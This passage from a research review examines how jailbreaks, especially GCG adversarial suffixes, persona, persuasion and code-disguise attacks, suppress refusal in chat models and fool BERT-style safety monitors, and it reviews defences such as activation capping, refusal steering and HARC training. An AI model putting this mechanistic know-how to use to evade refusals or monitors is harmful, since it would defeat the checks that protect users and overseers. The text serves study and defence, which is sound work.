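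*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, also from ICML 2026, found this sequence in four classifiers from the BERT family, language models that developers often use to label text. GCG can fool a classifier into labelling harmful text as safe. When the researchers swapped activations between runs, they found that the signal formed in early MLP layers at the suffix tokens, and attention then carried it to the rest of the text.

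Strings from separate GCG searches also activated the same small set of MLP neurons. The researchers could interpret these neurons well enough to write readable text that had a similar effect, even on a monitor about ten times larger. In these classifiers, at least, a gibberish string produces some of the same internal activity as readable text. Its effect comes partly from cues that the classifier learned in training and relies on too heavily.

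A model can process a misleading cue learned from ordinary training data in much the same way as an adversarial string. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) studied film-review classifiers that had learned to associate certain actors' names with good or bad reviews. The first MLP layer was especially important for processing the name, and a few attention heads in late layers then affected the label.

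Unlike a chat model, however, a classifier only assigns a label, so it has no refusal to bypass and no assistant marker where a refusal might form. BERT models also let tokens attend to later ones, so a suffix can change how the model processes the text before it, which it can't do in a chat model. Researchers would need to find the same neurons in a chat model before concluding that gibberish suppresses refusal this way.

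Yeo and colleagues provide closer evidence for readable suffixes. They added one to a request token by token and measured the refusal features after each token. In an example from Gemma 2 2B, a single word that presented the request as fictional caused most of the drop in those features' activation. After that word was added, suppressing the model's harm features made much less difference than before. The word seems to have acted on refusal at much the same point as the harm features do. A reader can see why that word might matter, which is rarely true of a GCG string.

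### Shallow safety alignment

Hijacking a few tokens works so well partly because refusal depends heavily on them. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that several models based their safety decisions largely on information gathered at the chat template. They also found that reducing this dependence was a promising defence against jailbreaks. Even one token from the assistant marker can be enough to gather this information. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, inserting such a token into a harmful reply gave a much clearer signal of harm than inserting a line break.

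Refusal training also acts mainly on the first few tokens of the reply, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. The probability of a complete harmful reply is a product:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose, using invented figures, that training reduces the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of a harmful reply is then only 0.0009, so the model looks safe. A suffix that raises the first factor to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.45 without changing the second factor.

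Qi and colleagues tested this account by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse. They wrote 256 examples, in some of which the refusal came as late as 100 tokens into the answer. The training made several attacks less successful.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers supply the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
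| Researchers supply the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on Qi and colleagues' usual requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on the requests from the original GCG study | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model's ordinary helpfulness hardly changed. Against another model's answers, its win rate went from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Shallowness explains a good part of GCG's success, but probably not all of it. If a suffix only produced an agreeable opening, training the model to recover from such openings should have stopped GCG almost as completely as it stopped attacks that supplied the opening directly, but nearly a fifth of GCG attacks still worked. This agrees with the knockout on Gemma2-2B, where an agreeable opening was usually not enough for the attack to succeed once the team had blocked the suffix.

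Some defences make use of shallow alignment. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) argues that a defender can protect the first few tokens as easily as an attacker can target them. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current models' alignment as shallow, trains a model to write an assessment of the request and a decision before it replies. The training mainly affects the text around the decision instead of a stock refusal. After the decision, the trained model's probabilities gradually converge with those of an unaligned version, so an attack that changed the decision might still get a harmful answer.

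Shallow alignment makes it harder to call the bypass a choice. A person who has started to help with something harmful can stop partway, once they see where it is going. A model with shallow alignment has learned little that would make it stop, so the harmful answer may continue mostly because of how it began.

### Turning refusal back up

If a suffix works by suppressing refusal, restoring refusal inside the network should stop it. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried raising refusal permanently. They recorded which features were active while Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refused to write a manual for a Molotov cocktail, found one that reliably increased refusals, and held it at a high value. For comparison, they instead instructed the model to consider safety before it replied.

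| Phi-3 Mini | Normal | Safety instruction | Refusal feature held high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses unsafe prompts | 58.3% | 69.5% | 96.0% |
| Refuses safe prompts | 6.0% | 18.1% | 68.4% |
| Broad multiple-choice exam | 68.8% | 68.0% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics | 82.5% | 83.5% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model refuse nearly all the unsafe prompts, but also most of the safe ones, and it halved the exam scores. Refusals don't explain the lower scores, because the model never refused an exam question. Arditi and colleagues had removed the refusal direction with little damage to other abilities, but O'Brien and colleagues found that forcing a refusal feature upwards was much more disruptive, perhaps because the feature is also involved in unrelated tasks. Their tests covered disguised requests and long manipulative conversations but not gibberish suffixes.

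*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested GCG and strengthened refusal only when a detector flagged the prompt. On Mistral-7B, the detector flagged all 100 attacked prompts, and the attack's success rate fell from 41% to 18%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at 11%. The detector was the weak point, because an attack that avoids detection never triggers the defence.

The measured attack success rate depends heavily on the grader. In three runs of the experiment, strengthening refusal lowered the rate from 43.3% to 18.7% according to one grading model, and from 17.7% to 3.7% according to another. By both measures, it stopped more than half of the successful attacks, which is good evidence that losing the refusal signal helps to cause the bypass. The remaining attacks may have suppressed refusal too strongly for the defence to restore it, or they may have worked in some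 other way.

### When an edit creates an unnatural state

All of these experiments put the network into a state it was never trained for. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose that a model's normal activations for some concept fill a disc of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc, even though each number is normal on its own.

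Grant and colleagues found such off-distribution activations with three common kinds of intervention. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary prompts don't, because the model may then show the predicted behavior for an unrelated reason. Grant and colleagues stress that finding a shift doesn't by itself make an experiment's conclusion wrong.

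Researchers can reduce the risk of drawing the wrong conclusion from an intervention. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, replaced each neuron's activation with its average on safe requests, because setting it to zero can cause effects unrelated to safety. The study also compared the results with edits to 300 control neurons. It then repeated the search to find backup neurons, which take over when others stop working and can make an important component look dispensable.

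The knockout on Gemma2-2B is relatively mild by this standard. With the suffix blocked, the template tokens take in roughly what they would without it, and the model responds as it normally does to a harmful request. But a knockout that simply broke the model would also make attacks fail, since a garbled reply isn't a harmful answer. The copying experiment is less open to this objection, because the copied activations came from a real attack and random damage would rarely turn a failed attack into a competent harmful answer.

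### From small models to frontier models

The evidence comes disproportionately from vulnerable models, because researchers need successful attacks to study. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reported its GCG results on Mistral-7B for this reason. The same search succeeded on 6.7% of requests with Qwen2.5-7B and on none with Llama-3.1-8B. The details of the search must matter too, since Yeo and colleagues found GCG ineffective on Gemma 2 2B, the model Ben-Tov and colleagues used for most of their work.

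Some of the findings probably apply to larger models. In any chat model that uses standard attention and marks where its reply begins, information can pass from the end of the user's message to the first word of the reply. Attention sinks appear to arise generally from pre-training and not from a defect in a few small models. Researchers who want to explain why a suffix works on a frontier model therefore have good reason to start with this route.

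A suffix may not dominate a larger model to the same extent, because the model may spread refusal over more heads and directions and have more backups. Yin and colleagues examined a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but they had so few successful attacks that they treated the results as supplementary. In models that reason before answering, each token of the reasoning can attend to the harmful request again, so a suffix that controls the template tokens may lose its influence before the answer begins.

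Only the developer of a closed model can run these experiments on it, because outsiders have no access to the activations. A company could search for a suffix that breaks its own largest model's refusals, block the suffix's influence on the template tokens, and measure how often refusal returns. It could then publish that rate and keep the suffix private.

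## Whether suffixes push activations out of range or along meaningful directions

The blocking and copying experiments traced a suffix's influence to the chat-template tokens, but they didn't show how the suffix changes the activations at those tokens. In one of the two main accounts, the suffix pushes the activations off-distribution, outside the range that occurred in training, and refusal fails because the model never learned to refuse from there. In the other, the suffix moves the activations along directions that carry meaning for the model, much as a readable sentence would.

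The comparison with a seizure fits better if the suffix pushes activations out of range, because only how badly it disturbs the network would matter. A suffix that moves activations along meaningful directions is more like a hypnotic suggestion, which also bypasses a person's usual control, but through its content.

### The region around refused requests

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) made the main case for a version of the out-of-range account in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*. They ran 32,507 prompts through Vicuna-7B, an open chat model: 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreaks from seven kinds of attack. They recorded the activation at each prompt's last token and mapped each layer's activations in two dimensions, preserving the distances between prompts as closely as possible.

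The harmful requests formed a cluster, and most of the jailbreaks fell outside it. The gap appeared in the earliest layers and was widest in the early and middle ones. Gao and colleagues call the edge of the cluster the safety boundary, and argue that the model becomes less sensitive to harm beyond it. They also measured the gap without a map, by drawing a ball just large enough to hold 80% of the harmful requests' activations. Fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell inside it.

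Sample size matters here because earlier studies, which disagreed about where jailbreaks lie, had used about 100 prompts or fewer. When Gao and colleagues mapped activations from one middle layer using 60 prompts of each type, the jailbreaks appeared between the harmful and harmless prompts, but with 500 of each, they appeared on the harmful side.

But the sample pools very different attacks. Only 652 of the jailbreaks, about a sixth, came from GCG, which produces gibberish suffixes. Nearly half came from AdvPrompter, in which a language model writes the added text, and others came from PAIR's persuasive prompts or from hiding a word in ASCII art. The team found a similar shift in all of them, so gibberish suffixes are not the only attacks that leave the cluster.

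An activation can leave the cluster without leaving the normal range. The model refused the harmful requests in the sample, so any attack that suppresses refusal could move a request away from them, whether it pushes activations out of range or along a meaningful direction. A fifth of the ordinary harmful requests also lie outside the ball because of how the team drew it.

The paper describes where the jailbreaks land in two ways. Its text places them in a separate region that the model's safety check doesn't cover, while the caption to its map says they move into "the benign space". In the middle layers, they were closer to the harmless prompts. An activation that resembles those of harmless prompts is well within the model's normal range.

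### Shifting activations at random

To test the boundary directly, Gao and colleagues moved the activations of harmful requests in random directions:

a ← a + r·u

where a is the activation at one layer, u is a random direction of length 1, and r is the distance. With r at zero, the model refused more than 99% of the requests. As r grew, refusals fell at all four layers shown, with the steepest drop over a fairly narrow range of distances. The team took the point of steepest drop as an estimate of where the boundary lies. It was further out in later layers, which they read as a wider boundary. But activations usually grow in size from layer to layer, so the same distance is a smaller disturbance later on.

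The scoring is a bigger problem. The team searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as jailbroken, so a model that produced only noise would count as completely jailbroken.

An appendix shows how the model began its reply to one request, for software that exploits security flaws, at four shift distances. At a distance of 5 it refused normally, and at 30 it began to comply in a casual tone. At 80 it started with a comma, as if in mid-sentence, and declined. At 100 it complied again, but in the form of the first slide of a presentation. All four openings are readable, so the shift had not destroyed the model's command of language, but the last two suggest that it had lost track of the conversation. These openings, all from one request, don't show how often the replies stayed coherent or whether those that began to comply went on to give usable help.

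Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested the same idea on newer models and counted incoherent replies as safe. They combined 1,000 random directions with 100 harmful requests, all of which the models refused when their activations were not shifted. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time, at a strength that lowered its score on a broad multiple-choice exam by less than 1%. Qwen2.5-7B did so 3.8% of the time. The rate varied with the model and the request, and a much stronger shift raised it to 18% for one request on Llama-3.1-8B. In at least one other model, stronger shifts turned the replies into nonsense.

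A random disturbance can therefore switch off refusal and leave the model competent, as the out-of-range account requires, but it seldom does. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, GCG suffixes succeeded on 42% of the same 100 requests with the same Llama model. The two experiments used different graders, and the suffixes were found by search, while the random directions were not selected. Even so, the gap suggests that the direction of a shift matters a good deal more than its size.

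Geometry helps to explain why. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction you name. Vicuna-7B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a random shift of length r typically moves them only about

r / √4096 = r / 64

along the refusal direction. Random shifts are a good test of what distance does on its own, but a poor imitation of a suffix. If suffixes worked mainly by throwing the model into unfamiliar territory, sideways movement should have mattered more in Ball and colleagues' measurements, and random strings should have lowered the refusal signal in Arditi and colleagues' test.

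### Capping the extreme values

Gao and colleagues have stronger evidence in the defence they built. It replaces each number x in an activation with

x′ = α·tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is an average that the team computed from harmful requests, and α and β are settings. The function tanh never goes beyond 1 or −1, so x′ always stays within α of the average. With suitable settings, numbers near the average barely change and extreme ones move back towards it.

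On Vicuna-7B, this raised the refusal rate under GCG suffixes made for individual requests from 5.3% to 98.2%. The rate rose from 28.2% to 91.5% against PAIR, but only from 2.5% to 20.8% against AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm. The quality of the model's replies to ordinary prompts hardly changed. The GCG result is about suffixes specifically, and it is what we would expect if they work by making some of the numbers in an activation extreme.

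There are other explanations. The team chose the settings by testing them on requests with a GCG suffix attached, which gave the defence an advantage against GCG. The cap also changes the activation in many directions at once, possibly including the refusal direction. If so, it could restore refusal by undoing a push along that direction, even if the activation had never been out of range.

### Local changes and distinct regions

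A general breakdown should be visible across much of the network. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for one by comparing jailbreaks with harmless prompts in three instruction-tuned models. For each group of prompts, they averaged the attention between tokens and the size of the activations at each layer and token. The two groups' averages looked broadly alike and differed only in particular places. Kadali and Papalexakis describe these differences as changes on top of "otherwise normal model processing".

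This is only indirect evidence about suffixes, because the prompts used role-play, invented personas or orders to ignore the rules, and none contained GCG strings. Fluent role-play is probably among the inputs least likely to make a language model malfunction. Averages can also hide a breakdown that happens in different places for different prompts, and the size of an activation doesn't capture its direction. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (−4, 3) both have length 5 but are at right angles.

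The same study found that skipping the layers where jailbreaks stood out most blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and spoiled the responses to only 6 of 100 harmless prompts. But garbled responses to jailbreaks counted as successful blocks, so some of the 78 may have failed because the model stopped making sense.

In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu studied only suffix attacks, using the small model Llama-3.2-1B. A search produced a suffix for each of 800 harmful requests, but the model still refused 752 and answered only 47. Xu averaged the activations over the first eight tokens of each reply, then measured each reply's distance to its nearest neighbours among the refusals and among the harmful answers. The refusals were tightly clustered, while the harmful answers were scattered and, on average, about as close to the nearest refusals (2.91) as to the nearest other harmful answers (2.98).

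The harmful answers may be scattered for simpler reasons than suffixes throwing the model in all directions. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, so their activations should be similar, while an answer about fraud has little in common with one about malware. There were also 526 refusals and only 33 harmful answers, which makes it harder for a harmful answer to have another one close by. A small pilot is more informative about causes. Xu shifted activations in the direction that leads from the average harmful answer to the average refusal. This stopped 11 of 14 harmful answers, nine of which became refusals, and all 50 harmless replies stayed harmless. If suffixes had broadly disrupted the model's activations, one simple shift would be unlikely to restore coherent refusals.

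Models that process images show something similar. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, paired openly harmful requests with images, which can weaken refusal even when the image is blank. The activations from successful attacks occupied a separate region. In the middle and later layers, a simple probe could distinguish them almost perfectly from those of harmless prompts and refusals. These attacks used images rather than suffixes, so the result is only a parallel.

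Activations in a separate region can still be normal. French and English prompts, for example, could fall into separate regions while the model works normally on both. To show that an activation is out of range, researchers would have to compare it with activations from the full variety of ordinary prompts, including code, lists and badly typed messages, and find none near it.

### Improbable text and ordinary activations

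An abnormal string doesn't necessarily produce an abnormal activation. Most GCG suffixes have very high perplexity, which means the text is improbable, but the network can turn very different texts into similar activations. If a model correctly answers both a misspelled question and its corrected version, it has probably represented them in much the same way by the time it replies, even though the strings differ a lot.

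Attention also limits how unusual the result can be. A head's weights are never negative and add up to one, so its output is a weighted average of the contents of the tokens it attends to, and can't be more extreme than they are. For example, if a head gives a weight of 0.3 to a token whose content is (2, 0) and 0.7 to one whose content is (0, 2), the output is (0.6, 1.4), which lies on the line between them. This limit is only partial, because the contents at the gibberish tokens may themselves be unusual. The model also adds the outputs of many heads together, and a sum of ordinary parts can still be unusual, as in Grant and colleagues' disc example.

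Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, showed that models can extract ordinary content from text that looks like noise. They used a gradient search much like GCG, but looked for strings that a model would translate back into a given sentence. The resulting strings contain many stray symbols and fragments of code. The team then asked models plain-English questions about the strings' content, which concerned invented companies and people, so the models couldn't answer from memory.

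Five models not used in the search answered 80% of these questions correctly when given the optimised strings, 98% when given the original sentences, and 54% when given versions with the words shuffled and special characters inserted. On simple arithmetic problems, they scored 54% with the optimised strings, 88% with the originals and 27% with the shuffled versions. The optimised strings therefore carried more information than a jumble of the right keywords.

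The search selected these strings for their meaning, whereas GCG selects jailbreak suffixes only for getting the model to begin its reply agreeably. Many of the original words also survive in the strings, and Duan and colleagues conclude that models interpret them by ignoring the noise and piecing together the rest. Their results show that unreadable text can have a meaning for a model, but not that any given suffix does.

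By contrast, *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) found that, on ordinary language tasks, machine-generated prompts produced different attention patterns and activated different units than human-written prompts, even when the output was similar. The researchers suggested that only natural language engages the model's properly linguistic mechanisms. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), a later study of six models that included the same three researchers, suggested that such prompts are more like natural language than the earlier results implied. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected the output, and human experts could identify the most influential tokens after the fact. Deleting or changing parts of a machine-generated prompt sometimes had the same effect as doing so to natural text.

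The two findings are compatible, because a string may produce unusual activations at some points in the network and still end up represented as an ordinary instruction. The state at the last template token matters most for refusal.

### Concepts that a suffix shifts

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) measured that state under GCG suffixes, using directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories expressing one concept and 1,000 matched stories expressing its opposite, in five languages and ten genres. The direction for a pair is the average activation over the first set of stories minus the average over the second, the same method Arditi and colleagues had used with harmful and harmless requests.

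The team checked that the directions also worked outside the stories. In samples of real chats and web pages, each of the 1,036 directions picked out at least one passage that a separate model judged to be about the right concept. Adding a direction to the activations also changed what a model wrote. When the team added the overclaiming direction to Qwen3-8B's activations and asked why a user should prefer it to its rivals, it called itself "the ultimate genius".

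They then made GCG suffixes for 520 harmful requests on three models and measured the activation just before the reply, with and without the suffix. On Qwen3-8B, the suffixes moved the average activation away from refusing to help with bioweapons and towards helping, from resisting hypothetical framings towards accepting them, and from rejecting harmful requests written in cipher towards fulfilling them. On Gemma 2 9B, one of the largest shifts was from a principled stance to pragmatic compromise. Several safety concepts recurred in the top-ten lists for different models and sets of requests, which would be unlikely if the rankings were mostly noise.

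Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether these directions affected the reply. In each model, they took the five directions that had shifted most and pushed the activation back along them one at a time, at the last token only. They did the same with three random directions. The table shows the average harmfulness of the replies on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Average harmfulness of replies | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 9B |
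|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.008 |
| With suffix | 0.527 | 0.340 | 0.101 |
| With suffix, pushed back along concept directions | 0.079 | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| With suffix, pushed along random directions | 0.377 | 0.332 | 0.103 |

Pushing the activations back removed most of the suffixes' effect on Qwen and about half of it on Llama. On Qwen, pushing in random directions produced a third of the improvement, so part of it came from merely disturbing the network, which fits the fragility of suffixes to small changes. Random directions did almost nothing on Llama. Pushing back turned at most 0.6% of replies to harmless prompts into refusals, whereas O'Brien and colleagues made Phi-3 Mini refuse most safe prompts by holding a refusal feature high throughout the reply.

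Of the studies that compare the two accounts, this one has the best evidence about suffixes. A small set of directions worked much better than random ones of equal strength, which is hard to explain if the model was merely out of range. This suggests that the suffix had moved the activation in a particular way that researchers could largely reverse.

The shifts alone do not explain why suffixes succeed, though. They were about as large in Gemma as in Llama, but the suffixes succeeded on 9.8% of requests in Gemma and 38.1% in Llama. The team also averaged the activations over all requests, including those where the attack failed, so the lists show the general effect of suffixes rather than what distinguishes the successful ones. The team compared each request with and without its suffix, so any added text might cause some of the shift.

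### What a label can and can't tell us

A label such as "fulfilling ciphered requests" describes the stories that produced a direction, but the direction may represent something broader in the model. Eight of the ten largest shifts in Qwen were away from refusing, rejecting or resisting something, so those eight directions probably all have a large refusal component.

A small invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for refusal and the second for whether the request is in cipher. Stories about refusing ciphered requests might give the direction (0.8, 0.6). A suffix that only lowers refusal moves the activation by (−2, 0). The movement along the concept direction is

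(−2 × 0.8) + (0 × 0.6) = −1.6

so researchers would record a large shift towards fulfilling ciphered requests, although the number for ciphers never changed.

The measurement also doesn't show whether activations have moved away from a concept or towards its opposite. A fall in the cosine with "refusing bioweapon assistance" from 0.2 to zero is the same size as a fall from zero to −0.2. In the first case, the model has stopped representing a refusal but has not come to represent a wish to help.

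Some of Llama's ten largest shifts have odd labels, such as from guilt to innocence, from inclusive to exclusive design, and from removing barriers to erecting them. It is hard to see why a string that gets a model to explain fraud should have anything to do with design. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large reading along one direction can come from a neighbouring or correlated one, and many of their directions nearly coincide. In Qwen, for example, the directions for warmth and empathy have a cosine similarity of 0.94.

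Pushing activations along a labelled direction can have effects that the label doesn't explain. Korznikov and colleagues found that pushing along directions with harmless labels broke refusal in Llama-3.1-8B about as often as pushing along random ones. Each label accurately described one effect of its direction but had no evident connection with the loss of refusal.

Researchers could test the labels by subtracting the refusal direction from each concept direction and repeating the measurements. If the shift towards accepting hypothetical framings survived, the suffix would be acting somewhat like a fictional pretext, in a form people can't read. If the shift disappeared, the suffix would have lowered refusal without supplying anything like a pretext, and the listed concepts would mostly be different names for that drop in refusal.

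## Whether the model still registers the harm

A suffix that lowers the refusal signal may leave the model still representing the request as harmful, or it may remove that representation too. The reply would look the same in both cases. The difference matters for the seizure comparison because impaired awareness is one of the four marks, and a representation of harm is the nearest measurable counterpart to awareness in a model. Awareness also differs between the human cases, since a person whose arm jerks during an aware focal seizure knows what is happening, while Parks, according to his doctors, did not.

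### Two signals at two tokens

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their refusal direction represented harm or only the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining models at two tokens: the last token of the user's instruction, when the model has read the whole request, and the last chat-template token, just before it replies. They had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens were missing, which suggested that refusal forms between these two tokens.

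Harm and refusal are hard to tell apart in a model's activations because a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, all plainly worded and without jailbreaks. They checked whether the activations for these requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones.

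At the last instruction token, the exceptions grouped by harm, so a harmful request that the model answered still lay close to other harmful requests. At the last template token, they grouped by what the model did. The team also examined the other template tokens and the two tokens before the end of the request, but both kinds of exception grouped by harm in every model only at the last instruction token.

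The harmfulness direction is calculated as a difference between averages, like the refusal direction, but at the last instruction token. Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the two directions in Llama 2 is only about 0.1, so they are almost at right angles. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of harm, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Yeo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they separated category-specific harm features from shared refusal features.

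Part of the grouping evidence is weaker than it looks. To find harmful requests that the model answered, Zhao and colleagues ran models without the closing template tokens. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) repeated this on 18 models and found that removing the tokens mostly made the replies incoherent. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as answered rose from 39 to 226, but the model had really complied with only 10% of them, down from 88%. Many of the supposed exceptions were therefore requests that the model had failed to answer sensibly.

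### The reply-inversion test

Grouping shows what information is present at a token, but not how a direction affects the model's output. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different words.

In the reply-inversion test, each request was followed by a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A model normally begins its reply to a harmful request with a negative word, but here the correct answer to a harmful request is an agreeable one. Zhao and colleagues' slides illustrate the results with two requests.

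| Request | Answer with no edit | After editing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

In the last cell, strengthening the refusal signal changed the answer to "No", even though this should not make a bomb look safer. The refusal direction seems to have made a negative word more likely, regardless of what that word meant in context. The harmfulness direction, by contrast, changed the answer as a change in judgment would.

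In an ordinary conversation, adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse, so the direction can't merely favour agreeable words like "Certainly".

The forced choice between two words makes the result look cleaner. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers said that when the model wasn't limited to two words, adding the refusal direction sometimes made it ignore the question and decline to answer, and sometimes made it give an answer similar to "No".

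The test used plain requests and edited activations. It is good evidence about what the two directions represent, but researchers still have to measure how a jailbreak affects them.

### Where the last instruction token falls

An adversarial suffix comes at the end of the user's message, so the last instruction token is the last token of the gibberish rather than of the harmful request. A harmfulness measurement taken there shows how much of the harm signal the model has carried forward through the suffix.

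A suffix can't affect how the model represents the tokens before it. (The exception is when the first characters of the suffix merge with the last word of the request into a different token.) If a model represents a burglary request as harmful at the request's last token when it reads the request alone, it has exactly the same representation there during the attack. The suffix can only keep later tokens from using this information, or add something that outweighs it.

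Unlike a suffix, role-play or persuasion text often comes before the request or runs through it, so it can change how the model represents the request. A persona description at the start of a message, for example, can affect every token of the request that follows. This difference between the usual forms of the two families applies to any chat model with standard attention, including closed models that outsiders can't examine. But it depends on the order of the text, because a readable excuse placed after the request can't change the activations at the request either.

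Even an unchanged representation of the harm at one token can affect the reply only if later tokens attend to it. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that successful suffixes supply most of the information the template tokens receive. It is therefore more useful to measure how much of the harm signal remains at the end of the suffix and during the reply.

### What each kind of attack does to the signal

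Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. They scored each prompt by how much closer its activation was to those of refused harmful requests than to those of answered harmless ones. The score at the last token of the instruction measured harmfulness, and the score at the last token of the chat template measured refusal. The jailbreaks had negative refusal scores overall, but some still had high harmfulness scores.

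The slides say that models identify the jailbroken prompts as harmful but decide not to refuse them. The abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* claims this only for certain jailbreak methods. The narrower claim fits the scores better, since they stayed high for only some of the jailbreaks.

The team also built a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a prompt if the model's activations at the last instruction token look more like those of harmful requests than those of harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasive prompts that had worked against a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify harmful content. By this measure, when a persuasive prompt worked, the Qwen2 model's activations usually still registered the harm.

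In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern for prompts that an attacking model had rewritten. They measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B during three kinds of successful attack: DAN, which asks the model to play a persona without rules; PAIR, which rewrites the request persuasively; and CodeAttack, which disguises it as a programming task. The table shows their results for a late layer of the Llama model, and they report similar patterns in Qwen.

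| Prompt | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Harm signal during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Active |
| DAN (persona) | Active | Suppressed | Active |
| PAIR (rewriting) | Suppressed | Active | Active |
| CodeAttack (code disguise) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

DAN fits the idea of a model that registers harm and answers anyway. Under CodeAttack, the model processed the prompt much like a harmless one, so its failure to refuse resembles a mistake about the facts rather than a seizure. A person who carries a sealed package without knowing what is inside makes the same kind of mistake.

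The PAIR result is puzzling because the model answered even though its refusal signal was active. Yu and colleagues had found that PAIR moved activations away from the refusal direction, and *HARC* states elsewhere that successful attacks suppress that direction. The models, layers and measurement methods differ, so the two studies may not have measured quite the same thing.

Latent Guard usually detected harm in persuasive prompts, but PAIR's prompts suppressed the harm signal. This may be because PAIR keeps rewriting a request until the target complies, which could favour versions that hide the harm. By contrast, a persuasive appeal can state the request openly and argue for answering it.

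Chua and colleagues left suffixes found with gradients, such as GCG's, out of their tests because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed that kind of attack. But Arditi and colleagues measured only the refusal direction, so their analysis can't show whether a GCG suffix leaves the harm signal active, as DAN did, or suppresses it, as CodeAttack did.

### Recognition during the reply

Chua and colleagues computed two more directions from the reply, using activations averaged over its first 32 tokens. They found the harm direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, and the refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful replies to the same requests. For the second comparison, they produced the harmful replies by removing the original refusal direction from the model.

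In successful DAN and PAIR attacks, both signals were strong during the reply, even though PAIR had suppressed the harm signal beforehand. The signals were weaker under CodeAttack but still distinguishable from those of harmless replies. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises what it is writing, but too late to change course. We would expect this from shallow safety alignment.

"Recognises" may be too strong a word for this measurement. A model has to represent malware to write about it. Once the reply contains explicit instructions, the model's activations will differ from those for a cake recipe, whether or not the content makes the model more likely to stop. The measurement shows that information about harm is available during the reply. It would be better evidence of recognition if the model were more likely to stop when the signal was made stronger.

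Chua and colleagues tried to create that link with a training method, also called HARC, that teaches the model to activate the harm and refusal directions together on harmful requests, before and during the reply. The table compares it with ordinary training on the same examples of refusals and harmless replies. The persuasive prompts are of the kind Zeng and colleagues developed.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | HARC |
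|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR succeeds | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasive prompts succeed | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack succeeds | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Refuses harmless requests that sound harmful | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

HARC had little effect on CodeAttack, perhaps because the original model had almost no harm signal to strengthen there. But ordinary refusal training stopped PAIR about as well as HARC did, so the drop in PAIR's success is weak evidence that linking the two signals caused it.

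HARC's clearer advantage over ordinary refusal training is that the model refused fewer harmless requests. Tying refusal to the harm signal should have this effect if the signal distinguishes dangerous requests from those that merely contain an alarming word. But HARC, unlike ordinary refusal training, also penalised changes to the model's replies to harmless prompts, which could account for much of the difference.

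### A mechanism in common

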